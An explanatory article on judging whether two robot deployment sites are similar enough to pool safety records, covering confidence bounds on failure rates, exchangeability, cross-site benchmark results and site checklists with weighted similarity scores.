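# Judging when two robot deployment sites are similar enough to share evidence

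## What does it mean for two sites to share evidence?

Sharing evidence between robot deployment sites means counting a robot's safety record at one site towards the decision to use it at another. Owners, and the assessors who judge whether a safety argument holds, must decide whether to do this whenever a robot moves, because dangerous failures are rare and a new site would need thousands of runs before its own record became useful evidence. Safety engineers call a claim that rests on earlier service a proven-in-use argument. The underlying theory comes from statistics, and much of it goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who worked out in the 1930s when past observations justify expectations about future ones.

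In an invented example, a mobile robot has made 3,000 runs at warehouse A (the source site) with no hazardous failure, and its owner wants to start it at warehouse B (the new site) in another town. A *site* is one place where a robot works, including the building, objects, people and procedures there. A *run* is one occasion on which the robot could fail, here one crossing of an aisle that people also use. The robot's *policy* is the learned program that turns its sensor readings into actions, and its *failure rate* is the probability that a run ends in a failure of a stated kind. How many of A's 3,000 runs may the owner count as evidence for B?

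### Failing at the job and failing dangerously

The first step is to specify the kind of failure. In a *task failure* the robot does not finish the job, and in a *hazardous failure* it does something that could hurt someone. A robot that stops in front of a fallen box and waits for help fails at its task without endangering anyone, while one that clips a picker's ankle may still deliver on time. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test suite for policies that act on camera images and verbal instructions, classifies every run on both counts, as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure.

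A robot can complete its task unsafely, and this is easy to overlook. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that moves a coffee can onto a plate, as instructed. The bottle that the can was holding up falls. A conventional goal check still marks the run as a success because the can is on the plate. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored 24 policies on two existing simulated benchmarks and found that unsafe successes were common. The fifteen tabletop policies that finished more than 90% of their tasks broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs, and in kitchen scenes 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke one.

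Those percentages are not injury rates, because the scenes contain no people and the rules are strict: pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres can break one. The rankings are more useful. The policy GR00T-N1.7 finished its tasks 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B, but a smaller share of its runs were safe (72.0% against 77.4%). So a good task record is a poor proxy for a good hazard record, at least in simulation.

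A log of completed deliveries at A is therefore evidence only about task failures. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) criticizes a household benchmark for the same reason, because a robot that drops the knife on the floor while slicing vegetables loses no points. The 3,000 clean runs are evidence about hazard only if somebody at A was looking for hazardous failures, using a definition that B will also use.

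### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Write q for the hazardous failure rate at A. If every run has the same chance q of a hazardous failure, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next, then the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. The larger q is, the smaller that probability. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate that the observed runs do not rule out at a stated confidence, and for 95% confidence it is the value of q at which a clean record has become a one-in-twenty event:

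$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so q ≈ 3/n. For A, that is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

The "95%" refers to the method. If the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, a record as clean as A's would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, and 3,000 runs are not enough to tell which. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n rule to doctors reading reports of operations without complications, when the series has more than 30 patients. For shorter series, the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives upper bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

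One hazardous failure among the 3,000 would raise A's bound to about 1 in 630, by the standard exact method that *CORE-RL* (2026) applies to learned policies. *CORE-RL* also separates two numbers that people tend to confuse. The confidence level concerns uncertainty about the failure rate, and the acceptable failure rate is how much risk the owner will tolerate. If A has no failures, requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% raises its bound to about 1 in 650, even though the robot's actual failure rate hasn't changed.

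The assumption that runs are independent is doubtful. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated. In a warehouse, for example, 100 crossings on one quiet day share the same floor, staff and light. In the extreme case, all 100 runs in a day succeed or fail together, so 3,000 runs over 30 days amount to 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 1 in 10. The real figure for any warehouse lies between this and the bound for independent runs, but the number of runs alone isn't enough to determine it.

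### Counting A's runs at B

Site B starts with no runs of its own, so the owner's claims there depend entirely on how much of site A's record counts. The table shows the bound at B under four assumptions about how much counts, first with no local runs and then after 300 clean ones.

| A's runs that count at B | Bound on the first day | Bound after 300 clean runs at B |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
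| Half | 1 in 500 | 1 in 600 |
| A tenth | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| None | no bound at all | 1 in 100 |

At 100 crossings a day, B would need a month without failures to match the evidence it gets on the first day if A's runs count fully. The two middle rows use the crude method of multiplying A's runs by a weight and adding them to B's. A's log doesn't determine that weight, so a bound based partly on A's runs holds only if the weight is appropriate.

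Full counting can badly understate a site's failure rate, and the error can go unnoticed for a while. Suppose B's true hazardous failure rate is 1 in 200 because B has blind corners and A has none. After 300 clean runs at B, the owner who counts everything claims a bound of 1 in 1,100. At B's true rate, there is about a 22% chance of 300 runs without a hazardous failure, so B's early record may not reveal the mistake.

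### Exchangeability

The top row of the table rests on a judgement that statisticians, following de Finetti, call exchangeability. Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Bayesian Theory*, introduce it through labels. Let x₁ be 1 if the first run ends in a hazardous failure and 0 otherwise, and so on for the later runs. The runs are exchangeable, for a particular person, if that person finds the labels "uninformative", meaning that every reordering of the same outcomes gets the same probability:

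$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)})$$

for every permutation π. Two sites are exchangeable when this still holds after someone mixes their runs together. Swap the tags "A" and "B" on any of the runs, and no prediction changes.

De Finetti proved that a person who judges an infinite series of yes-or-no outcomes exchangeable must reason as if the outcomes were independent and had the same unknown probability. The formula (1 − q)^n makes the same assumption. We can therefore combine the runs from A and B in one bound if we judge them exchangeable, but otherwise we need another argument for combining them.

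In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981) use exchangeability to connect a population or sample to a new individual, so that we can make inferences from the first to the second. Here the sample is the 3,000 runs at A and the new individual is the first run at B. In the earlier report version of the paper, Lindley and Novick (1979) add that exchangeability always concerns a stated quantity, so units can be exchangeable in one respect and not in another. Two warehouses with the same racking and totes may well be exchangeable in task failures, but if B lets visitors walk the aisles, they are probably not exchangeable in hazardous failures.

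Three features of the concept matter for robots, and newcomers tend to misunderstand at least one.

Treating two sites as exchangeable is a judgement that comes before the data. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that de Finetti meant exchangeability as an expression of what a person knows, not a physical property of the things observed. In their example, an urn holds a fixed but unknown number of white balls, and the draws are exchangeable because the person drawing sees nothing informative in their order. Clean runs at site A, however many, cannot show that site B is like A, because they include no data from B. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, go further than de Finetti. They hold that judgements of similarity are more basic than judgements of probability and are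 central to all statistical work, including work that uses no probability model. They also ask how far such judgements can rest on data and how far they must rest on "pure faith", a question that an assessor comparing two sites also faces.

Exchangeable sites need not be identical. A and B can differ in ways that the person judging sees as irrelevant to the failure in question, such as their postcodes or the colour of their doors. Individual runs can differ too, some wet and some dry, as long as knowing the site doesn't help predict which runs are wet.

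Judging that runs are exchangeable across two sites also takes more than having no reason to expect one site to be worse. Suppose an owner knows that one of two warehouses has a polished floor and the other a rough one, but not which. The owner has no reason to expect more trouble at A than at B, but the runs are still not exchangeable across the sites. A hazardous skid at A would be a sign that A has the polished floor, so it would raise the forecast for A more than the forecast for B. Knowing of no reason why B should be worse therefore justifies only some borrowing of evidence between the sites.

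Fortini and Petrone quote a 1938 note in which de Finetti illustrates the cases in between with tosses of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, all the tosses are exchangeable. If they are completely different, the tosses form two separate series, and one coin is no guide to the other. If they look almost alike, the tosses of one still influence expectations about the other, though less directly. These three cases match the rows of the table, with warehouses in place of coins. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) describes the two extremes as degenerate, since the first ignores which population each observation came from and the second ignores the similarities between populations. For two groups, *Measuring Partial Exchangeability with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) suggests the correlation between the two unknown parameters,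 here the two failure rates, as an intuitive measure of where a case lies. If the rates are independent, there is no borrowing. Otherwise, the influence of A's data weakens as B's own data accumulate. Statistical models that pool many sites estimate the variation between sites, and hence the amount of borrowing, from the data, but two warehouses with no failures provide almost no information for that estimate.

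New information can also destroy exchangeability. Fortini and Petrone imagine a clinical trial in several hospitals. If every hospital gives the same treatment, the hospitals' names carry no information and the hospitals are exchangeable. If the doses differ, the names matter. The less an owner knows about B, the more easily it seems to have no relevant differences, so an owner who has never visited may sincerely call two buildings alike when a safety engineer would quickly tell them apart. Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020), in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, repeat the textbook view that an exchangeable model is always appropriate once it includes enough relevant information. They add that, for causal questions, people often have to decide from prior knowledge alone what counts as enough. For a robot, that prior knowledge is mostly about how it fails.

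### Sorting the runs by condition

When the site tag does carry information, the remedy is often to identify that information. Suppose B has more wet floors than A. A run at B is then not exchangeable with a run at A, but a wet-floor run at B may be exchangeable with a wet-floor run at A. Lindley and Novick call this exchangeability in X given Y, where X is the outcome and Y the condition. Two sites are *conditionally exchangeable* if their runs are exchangeable once sorted by the conditions in which they took place. A *condition class* is a group of runs that share stated conditions, and a site's *mix of conditions* is the share of its runs that falls into each class. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that conditioning on the right variable makes it possible to predict the unseen from the seen.

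The medical example in Lindley and Novick's report shows why the sorting matters. Of 80 patients, 40 received a treatment and 50% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the 40 who did not receive it. But among men, 60% recovered with the treatment and 70% without it, and among women, 20% recovered with it and 30% without it. The treatment looked better overall because three-quarters of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often whether or not they were treated. For a new patient, the treatment is the worse choice. A warehouse's overall failure rate can mislead in the same way if the site's good record is due to dry floors and empty aisles.

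They then use the same numbers for a different example. The patients become plants, the treatment becomes a white variety, recovery becomes high yield, and sex becomes height. Now the overall totals are the right guide and the totals sorted by height mislead, because the variety influences how tall a plant grows, and a grower cannot choose the two separately. Warehouses have both kinds of condition. Floors are wet whether or not a robot crosses them, but a group of people gathers around a stalled robot only because it stalled, so an engineer who surveys B before the robot arrives will count no such groups.

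In symbols, the failure rate at B is a sum over condition classes c:

$$r_B = \sum_c m_B(c)\, q_B(c)$$

m_B(c) is the share of B's runs that fall in class c, and q_B(c) is the failure rate within that class. The sum for A has the same form, with m_A(c) and q_A(c). Conditional exchangeability lets us set q_B(c) equal to q_A(c) in every class, but the shares may still differ.

Sorting runs into finer classes makes it easier to believe that the runs being compared are alike, but it leaves fewer runs in each class. If 150 of A's 3,000 runs were on wet floors, the bound for wet floors alone is 3/150, or 1 in 50, which is twenty times weaker than the bound for all 3,000 runs.

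The owner's question now comes apart into three.

1. **Is it the same robot and software?** A lower camera, a heavier load or an updated policy turns A's record into the record of a different machine. Learned policies make this harder to check than it sounds, because an installer may adapt the policy to the new site. *Physical AI* notes that full fine-tuning, which is further training that can alter every weight in the network, risks losing earlier abilities, and that the lighter methods do not guarantee keeping them either. A policy that someone has retrained for B never ran at A.

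2. **Are the conditions present in the same proportions?** This one yields to counting. Someone can record how often the floor is wet or the aisle crowded at each site. If the proportions differ, A's record may still be usable after a recalculation of the bound with B's shares. A condition that never occurred at A is another matter, since there are no runs to reweight.

3. **Within one condition, is the failure rate the same?** "Wet floor" may mean mopped concrete at A and a film of ice-melt outside a cold store at B. "People in the aisle" may mean staff who have worked beside the robot for months, or temporary workers who have never seen one. Here judgement carries most of the load, because direct evidence costs so much. To show from B's own runs that its wet-floor failure rate is under 1 in 50 takes 150 clean wet-floor runs at B, and by then B has as much evidence about wet floors as A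 had to lend.

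## How far do a robot's failure rates differ from site to site?

The direct way to find out whether wet floors at two warehouses cause a robot to fail equally often is to run the same robot with the same policy at both. Robot benchmark developers seldom do this because they want to rank policies, and a ranking can hold at two sites even if the failure rates differ widely.

Most of the relevant measurements count task failures in laboratories and university buildings, though robotaxi crash records cover hazardous events on public roads. Robot researchers usually publish success rates, but a gap of five percentage points between two success rates is the same gap between the corresponding task failure rates.

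### Variation at a single place

Two measurements of a failure rate at the same site usually differ, and a comparison of two sites has to allow for that. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, measured this difference for two-armed robots on 18 physical tasks, such as stacking bowls and storing things in a safe. They standardized the hardware, lighting and object layout, and put three policies through all 18 tasks in three separate rounds, with ten runs per task in each round.

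The overall success rate varied little, with a standard deviation over the three rounds of 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the policy. Success rates on single tasks varied much more. The largest standard deviation was 23.1 points, for Physical Intelligence's policy π0.5 on the safe task. With ten runs per round, this means that two rounds had the same number of successes and the third had four more or four fewer. If the third round had been labelled "site A" and one of the others "site B", their failure rates would have differed by 40 points although nobody had changed anything.

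Chance explains much of this. If a robot succeeds with probability p, its success rate over n independent runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a robot succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 16 percentage points over ten runs and 5 points over 100. For a full round of 180 runs, at π0.5's 12.8% success rate on the public leaderboard, it is at most 2.5 points. Averaging therefore explains why the overall rate is steady.

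The policies' poor performance also makes the results look more repeatable. The other two policies succeeded in 7.2% and 4.4% of runs on the leaderboard. In 32 of the 54 combinations of policy and task, the success rate was identical in all three rounds, in most cases probably because the policy failed every time.

### A careful copy at a second location

*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the direct experiment. It presents a test set-up that other laboratories can rebuild for about $1,050. A cheap robot arm (the SO-101) sits inside a photographer's light box, which keeps out the room's lighting. The builder aligns the cameras by overlaying the live picture on a reference picture, and places the objects for every run in the same way. Each assembled arm has slightly different motor offsets, so a calibration step converts the policy's commands into that arm's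 angles.

Someone who had never used the benchmark then followed the written instructions to build a second set-up at a different location. Huang and colleagues ran four policies at both places, on five tasks like those in the training data and on three with new colours or objects. Every task had five starting scenes, and each policy tried every scene once at each place.

| Policy | Familiar tasks, original | Familiar tasks, copy | Changed tasks, original | Changed tasks, copy |
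|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 7 of 25 (28%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| SmolVLA | 10 of 25 (40%) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| π0 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| π0.5 | 18 of 25 (72%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| All four | 49 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 33 of 60 (55%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Altogether, the four policies succeeded in 82 of 160 runs at the original site and 78 of 160 at the copy, which is good agreement. They also ranked in the same order at both sites within each group of tasks.

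The agreement is weaker for single scenes. Huang and colleagues list the outcome of every run, so each run at the original can be paired with the run at the copy that used the same policy and starting scene. The outcomes differ in 42 of the 160 pairs. In 23 of these, a success at the original became a failure at the copy, and in 19 a failure became a success. The totals look similar because these reversals nearly cancel. The move may have caused some of them, but repeated runs at one place would also have produced reversals, as the *RoboDojo* rounds suggest. Each policy tried each scene only once per place, so the data are not enough to separate the two causes.

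The net loss of four successes is 2.5 percentage points. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 10 points worse at the copy to about 5 points better. A real difference of eight points between the two places could easily have gone unnoticed.

Huang and colleagues also chose the eight tasks because they had the highest success rates at the original. Some of those rates were high partly through luck that would not carry over to the copy, so we would expect slightly lower success rates there even if the two set-ups were identical. On the other hand, the choice made the test harder to pass by accident, because tasks on which every policy fails would have had the same success rate at both sites without showing that the sites were similar.

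This is a best case for the owner of warehouses A and B. The copy had the same scenes and the same model of light box, cameras and arm, and nobody can control the lighting in a warehouse as tightly as in a light box. Even so, the data only limit the difference to around 10 percentage points, or 1 run in 10, while the owner's bound on hazardous failures was 1 in 1,000.

Small differences appear even between set-ups in one room. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes three test cells built around the same cheap arm, where operators scored 2,518 runs of seven policies. The cells stood away from the windows under ordinary office lights, which nobody had matched. One enclosure had cut-down cardboard walls. In one cell, the front camera was misaligned for six of the seven policies. Some objects wore out during the evaluation, including a carton of eye drops and the velcro in the cable tasks.

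For each task, all seven policies used the same cell, which makes the comparison between policies fairer but means that no task has results from two cells. *ArmnetBench v0.1* lists agreement between cells as an open question and proposes running a shared set of tasks and policies on several cells. Until someone does this, we do not know whether a success rate from one cell holds for the cell beside it.

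### Many sites, ranked policies

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest collection of robot runs at different sites. Paid operators made 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026. The network covers campus and industry buildings in Singapore, homes in Malaysia and factories in China. Its settings, which include offices, libraries, food courts and parks, are much closer to ordinary deployment than a light box is.

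An operator picks a task that is possible with the objects at hand and writes an instruction. The system assigns two policies without revealing which they are. Both attempt the task one after the other, on the same robot and from the same starting arrangement, and the operator records how far each got and which did better. Nguyen and colleagues match the conditions within each pair because the outcome of a run depends on the robot, the objects and the surroundings as well as on the policy. If policy X succeeds in a library and policy Y fails in a canteen, the canteen may have caused the failure, so both policies need to be tested in the same place.

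This design removes the effect an owner wants to measure. Operators chose different tasks at different sites, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Policies succeeded in 30.7% of runs on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and in 0.4% of runs on tasks rated 9 or 10. A table of raw success rates by site would therefore mostly reflect how difficult the operators' chosen tasks were.

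The statistical model behind the ranking has the same limit. It gives each policy p an ability θ and each task t a difficulty β, and sets

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_t)}}$$

The model predicts that a policy succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, but it has no term for the site. If glare in a food court makes every task there harder, the model assigns those tasks a higher difficulty, and that estimate can't separate the effect of glare from the effect of an awkward object. Nguyen and colleagues publish no success rates by site, and such rates would be of little use for comparing sites unless the sites shared tasks.

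They tested whether the ranking depends on the choice of sites by splitting the sites at random into two halves, ranking the policies separately in each, and counting how many pairs of policies came out in the same order in both halves. About 85% of pairs did for the Franka, a research-grade single arm, and for a two-armed robot. Only 59% did for the SO-101, the arm that Huang and colleagues used, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

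The 85% is encouraging for choosing the better of two policies, but it is weak evidence that sites can share a safety record. Suppose one policy fails in 20% of runs at site A and 60% at site B, and another fails in 30% and 70%. The ranking is the same at both sites, but A's failure rates would badly underestimate B's. Averaging over half the sites also hides any single site that is unlike the rest.

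The 59% is just as hard to interpret. Sites may affect the SO-101 more, or the policies may be so evenly matched on it that chance decides their order. Splitting the runs at random could distinguish these explanations. If the two halves agreed much better than the sites do, the sites would be responsible for the disagreement.

*RoboColosseum* also has a second track, in which operators run each policy 25 times on each fixed task. Each task has one location, and the policies first train on 100 demonstrations recorded there. For example, π0.5 placed a mug on a coaster in all 25 runs in the Shenzhen office where its demonstrations were recorded. Before such training, it ranked last of five specialized robot policies on that type of arm, and afterwards it ranked first. The two tracks also differ in tasks, starting versions and scoring, so the training may not explain the whole change. Still,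 a policy's earlier ranking may not hold after its owner retrains it at a new site.

### Why a long record from one site leaves the question open

*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu et al., 2026) compared robots at the University of Bonn and ETH Zurich on opening doors and drawers in an IKEA shelf. A random generator decided which compartments held a door, a drawer or nothing, and researchers could rebuild any layout from its number. Over 568 runs, a four-legged Spot robot opened 71% of doors and 88% of drawers, and a wheeled Stretch robot opened 18% of doors and 64% of drawers.

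We cannot tell how much of these gaps came from the laboratories, because the laboratory, the robot and the software all changed together. The same researcher also rebuilt the shared layouts in both places, so the study does not capture any variation a second team would have introduced.

The study does show how much one robot's results depend on the layouts it faces. In the drawer task, Spot's success rate was 65.0% on one set of layouts, 87.5% on another and 100% on a third. Stretch's ranged from 51.3% to 70.7%. Someone who tested Spot on its worst set and Stretch on its best would have concluded that Stretch was the better robot. Part of the spread is due to chance, since each set held only a few layouts.

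Gläßer and colleagues separate the two sources of variation. Let σ² be the variance of the robot's true success rate from one layout to another, B the noise of single attempts, J the number of attempts at each door or drawer, and K the number of layouts. The variance of the robot's average score is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma^2+B/J}{K}$$

More attempts on the same layouts shrink only the B/J part of the variance. However large J becomes, the variance can't fall below σ²/K, and only more layouts can lower that limit.

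The same reasoning applies to sites as to layouts. A log from warehouse A may contain thousands of runs, but it covers only one site, so K is 1. In an invented example, a robot's task failure rate averages 10% across all warehouses, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them. After 10,000 independent runs at A, the owner knows A's rate to within about 0.6 points. The difference between A's rate and warehouse B's still has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 × √2) because both rates vary, and another 10,000 runs at A would not reduce it.

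Knowing σ for commercial sites would therefore settle how much A's runs are worth as evidence about B. Huang and colleagues report only one pair of places, and the difference between them is too small to distinguish from chance. The two set-ups were also nearly identical, so they are a poor guide to how much warehouses vary.

### Robotaxis in different cities

Robotaxi data come closer to what an owner needs because similar vehicles operate in several cities and their crashes are recorded. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, October 2026) reports on a study that ranked Phoenix first on this measure. According to the article, robotaxis are also safer than human drivers, and the gap is widest in Phoenix.

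A robotaxi's crash rate in a city depends on how the vehicle drives and on conditions in the city, including how other people drive. Comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers on the same streets roughly separates the two. Suppose robotaxis have 2 crashes per million miles in one city and 3 in another. If human drivers have 4 and 6, the robotaxis crash at half the human rate in both cities, and the second city may simply be more dangerous for everyone. If human drivers have 4 in both cities, local traffic is an unlikely explanation for the difference, and the robotaxis probably cope less well with something in the second city.

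An operator could forecast its robotaxis' crash rate in a new city by multiplying the human crash rate there by the ratio of robotaxi to human crash rates in the old city. This requires less than full exchangeability, because the crash rates may differ between the cities as long as the ratio is the same.

The two claims about Phoenix suggest that the ratio of robotaxi to human crash rates does not carry over to other cities. If the robotaxi crash rate is lowest in Phoenix and the gap to human drivers is widest there, then the ratio must also be lowest there. This holds whether the study measured the gap as a ratio or as a difference in crash rates, provided both claims concern the same kinds of crash. Using the Phoenix ratio to forecast crash rates in another city would then be too optimistic.

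The amount of over-optimism depends on how much crash rates differ between cities, which a ranking doesn't show. Even if the true rates were the same everywhere, chance would put one city at the top of the list, most likely one with few miles.

The comparison with human drivers has its own weaknesses. Robotaxis may keep to certain districts, roads or hours, while the human figures may cover a whole city. People may not report minor scrapes that a robotaxi company has to record. Human drivers may also differ between cities, and the same robotaxi would look better in a city with more reckless drivers. Software changes too, so a city where service started late may have had only the newest version. A fair comparison between cities would match the roads, the type of crash and the software version.

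Even then, an owner of warehouse robots would learn more about the method than about the number, because two warehouses may have less in common than robotaxi cities, which share traffic laws, road markings and lane widths.

### The test that a similarity measure must pass

Owners can't measure a robot's failure rate at a new site before deploying it there, so they judge by how similar the site looks to others. A *similarity measure* is any rule that scores how alike two sites are, such as a checklist of floor types or a distance between camera images. Such a score is useful for sharing evidence only if it predicts how close the sites' failure rates are. Across many pairs of sites, less similar pairs should differ more in failure rate, after allowing for sampling noise.

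The test requires the same robot, policy and task at every site. The observed failure rate f_i at site i is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, n_i. The similarity measure gives a distance d_ij for each pair of sites, and whoever computes it should not know the failure rates.

The allowance for noise works as follows. Two sites with identical true failure rates will still show different observed rates, so the raw squared difference is too large on average. The excess can be estimated from the data and subtracted:

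$$D_{ij}=(f_i-f_j)^2-\frac{f_i(1-f_i)}{n_i-1}-\frac{f_j(1-f_j)}{n_j-1}$$

If runs are independent, D_ij equals the true squared difference on average. For two sites with 8 and 14 failures in 100 runs each, the squared difference is 0.0036 and the noise terms add up to about 0.0020. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0016, which corresponds to a difference of about 4 points instead of the observed 6. For sites with 8 and 10 failures, D_ij is negative because the observed difference is smaller than chance alone would usually produce. A negative value is normal for a single pair. The measure passes if D_ij tends to rise with d_ij over many pairs.

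A useless measure could pass if the pairs of sites are treated as independent. The 124 sites form 7,626 pairs, but each site appears in 123 of them, so one odd site can create a strong trend. A Mantel test guards against this by shuffling the failure rates among the sites many times and checking how often the shuffled data show a trend as strong as the real one. A useless measure could also pass by chance when many are tried, so anyone who tries 50 measures and keeps the best should also test it on sites not used to choose it.

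The range of sites in the test also matters. A measure that distinguishes kitchens from warehouses will show a strong trend in a collection that contains both, even if it cannot distinguish one warehouse from another. The owner of A and B needs it to do the latter. So the test should include many pairs of sites that look alike, and a small distance should reliably go with a small difference in failure rate.

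Differences between sites are hardest to detect for hazardous failures. Suppose every site has made 3,000 runs and the true hazardous failure rate is 1 in 5,000 everywhere. About 55% of the sites would then record no hazardous failures, and the differences among the rest would be due to chance. If the true rates varied moderately around that level, the test would need far more runs per site to detect it. Researchers can run the test sooner on more common events, such as task failures, emergency stops or near misses. But a measure that passes on task failures may still fail on hazardous failures, because the two were only loosely related in the simulated benchmarks.

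Researchers would also have to record hazards separately from ordinary failures. In *RoboColosseum*, an evaluator may stop a run that risks damage to the robot or the objects, and the run counts as an ordinary failure. Evaluators halted one policy after a single run of a drawer task and another after nine runs of a microwave task, and the table counts the remaining runs as failures. A success rate of zero could therefore mean that the robot safely failed every run or that an evaluator had to stop it.

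None of the five robot benchmarks runs the pairwise test on real deployment sites. Huang and colleagues have data from only one pair of places, and the distance between them is almost zero. Gläßer and colleagues also have only one pair, with different robots. *ArmnetBench v0.1* has no task with results from two cells. Chen and colleagues repeated their rounds under standardized conditions.

Nguyen and colleagues are best placed to run this trial, because they already have the sites, the operators, and fixed tasks with written instructions, objects and success criteria. If they ran one of those tasks 25 times at each of 20 sites, with one policy and no local retraining, they would have 190 pairs of sites to compare. That would take 500 runs, and their operators made more than 11,000 in six weeks for the ranking. With 25 runs per site, each site's observed failure rate would have a standard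 deviation of up to 10 percentage points, so the trial could detect only large differences between sites. It would still give a first estimate of σ for places where people live and work.

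## Which features of a site change how often a robot fails?

The easiest way to compare two sites is with a checklist. Someone walks through both warehouses, records attributes such as floor type, lighting and aisle width, and compares the two lists without running the robot. The comparison predicts failure rates only if the list includes the right attributes and each is weighted correctly. Most of the evidence on which attributes matter, and how much, comes from laboratories and simulators, and most of it concerns task failures.

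### Describing a site

Robot manufacturers already publish checklists, because customers need to know whether a robot will work in their building. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), which makes robots that carry loads around factories and warehouses, includes one called *Evaluate environment* in its commissioning guide. The floor must be clean, dry and even, and slopes, gaps and sills must stay within the limits for the model. The coefficient of friction between the floor and the drive wheels, which measures how hard the wheels can push or brake before they slide, should be between 0.60 and 0.80.

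MiR warns that bright sunlight and reflective or transparent objects can make a robot's scanners and cameras miss real objects or detect ones that do not exist. It suggests putting a line of matte tape on glass at scanner height, and advises installers to consider the time of day and the season. Tight spaces cause frequent protective stops, and a robot that cannot detect enough fixed landmarks loses track of its position.

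This checklist is mostly about the building. It requires enough space and escape routes for people, but has no entry for wireless coverage or staff training. Schemes for automated driving are broader. They describe a vehicle's *operational design domain*, the conditions its makers designed it for. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) reviews several, including one from the US road safety agency NHTSA with six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity (which includes wireless coverage), environmental conditions and zones.

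The international standard ISO 34503 gives a taxonomy and format for such descriptions. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), it also defines a *target operational domain*, the conditions a vehicle will meet where it is meant to be used. MiR's limits describe the conditions a robot can handle. Warehouses A and B are two target domains, and both can be within those limits without being alike. A robot's shortest braking distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 1.5 m/s, that is 0.19 metres at a coefficient of 0.60 and 0.14 metres at 0.80. Both floors are within MiR's limits, but the robot needs a third more distance to stop on the one with less friction.

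For a warehouse, a list drawn from both kinds of scheme might look like this.

| Attribute | What to record | How it could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Brightness, direct sun, changes over the day | Cameras miss an object |
| Reflective and transparent surfaces | Glass, polished metal, plastic film | Scanners miss a wall or detect one that isn't there |
| Floor | Material, slope, wetness, friction with the robot's own wheels | The robot stops late or misjudges its position |
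| Aisle width | Narrowest point, blind corners | The robot stops often or meets people at short range |
| Object catalogue | Weight, size, surface, packaging | The gripper drops the load |
| Human traffic | Number of people, speed, routes | The robot hits someone or waits indefinitely |
| Wireless coverage | Dead spots, delays | The robot loses contact with a server or remote operator |
| Staff training | Who has worked beside the robot, and for how long | People step into its path |

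Some of these attributes matter for only one kind of failure or one kind of robot. A narrow aisle may do little except stop the robot, which is a task failure. A dead spot in the wireless network is harmless to a robot that does all its computing on board and never requests remote assistance.

### From a list to a score

The simplest score is the share of attributes on which two sites match. A *weighted distance* also takes account of how much they differ and how much each attribute matters:

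$$d(A,B)=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{|a_k-b_k|}{R_k}$$

Here a_k and b_k are the values of attribute k at the two sites, and R_k is the attribute's range of possible values, so each fraction lies between 0 and 1. For a non-numeric attribute, such as floor material, the fraction is 0 if the sites match and 1 if they don't. The weights w_k sum to 1.

The weights given to the attributes can decide the result of a comparison. In an invented example, the owner of warehouse A, which has 3,000 clean runs, compares it with warehouses B and C on ten attributes, of which only floor friction affects hazardous failures. Warehouse B matches A on the other nine, but its floor friction is 0.15, compared with 0.70 at A, because a washing line leaves a soapy film in the aisles. Warehouse C has the same floor friction as A but differs on the other nine.

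By simple matching, B is 90% similar to A and C is 10% similar. But suppose a picker steps out half a metre in front of a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s. At A and C the robot can stop in 0.16 metres. At B it needs at least 0.76 metres, so it is still moving at about 0.9 m/s when it reaches the picker. If this happens on one crossing in 400, A's record includes seven or eight encounters where the robot stopped in time. Each would be a collision at B, so B's hazardous failure rate is 1 in 400, but an owner who counts A's runs in full would claim a bound of 1 in 1,000.

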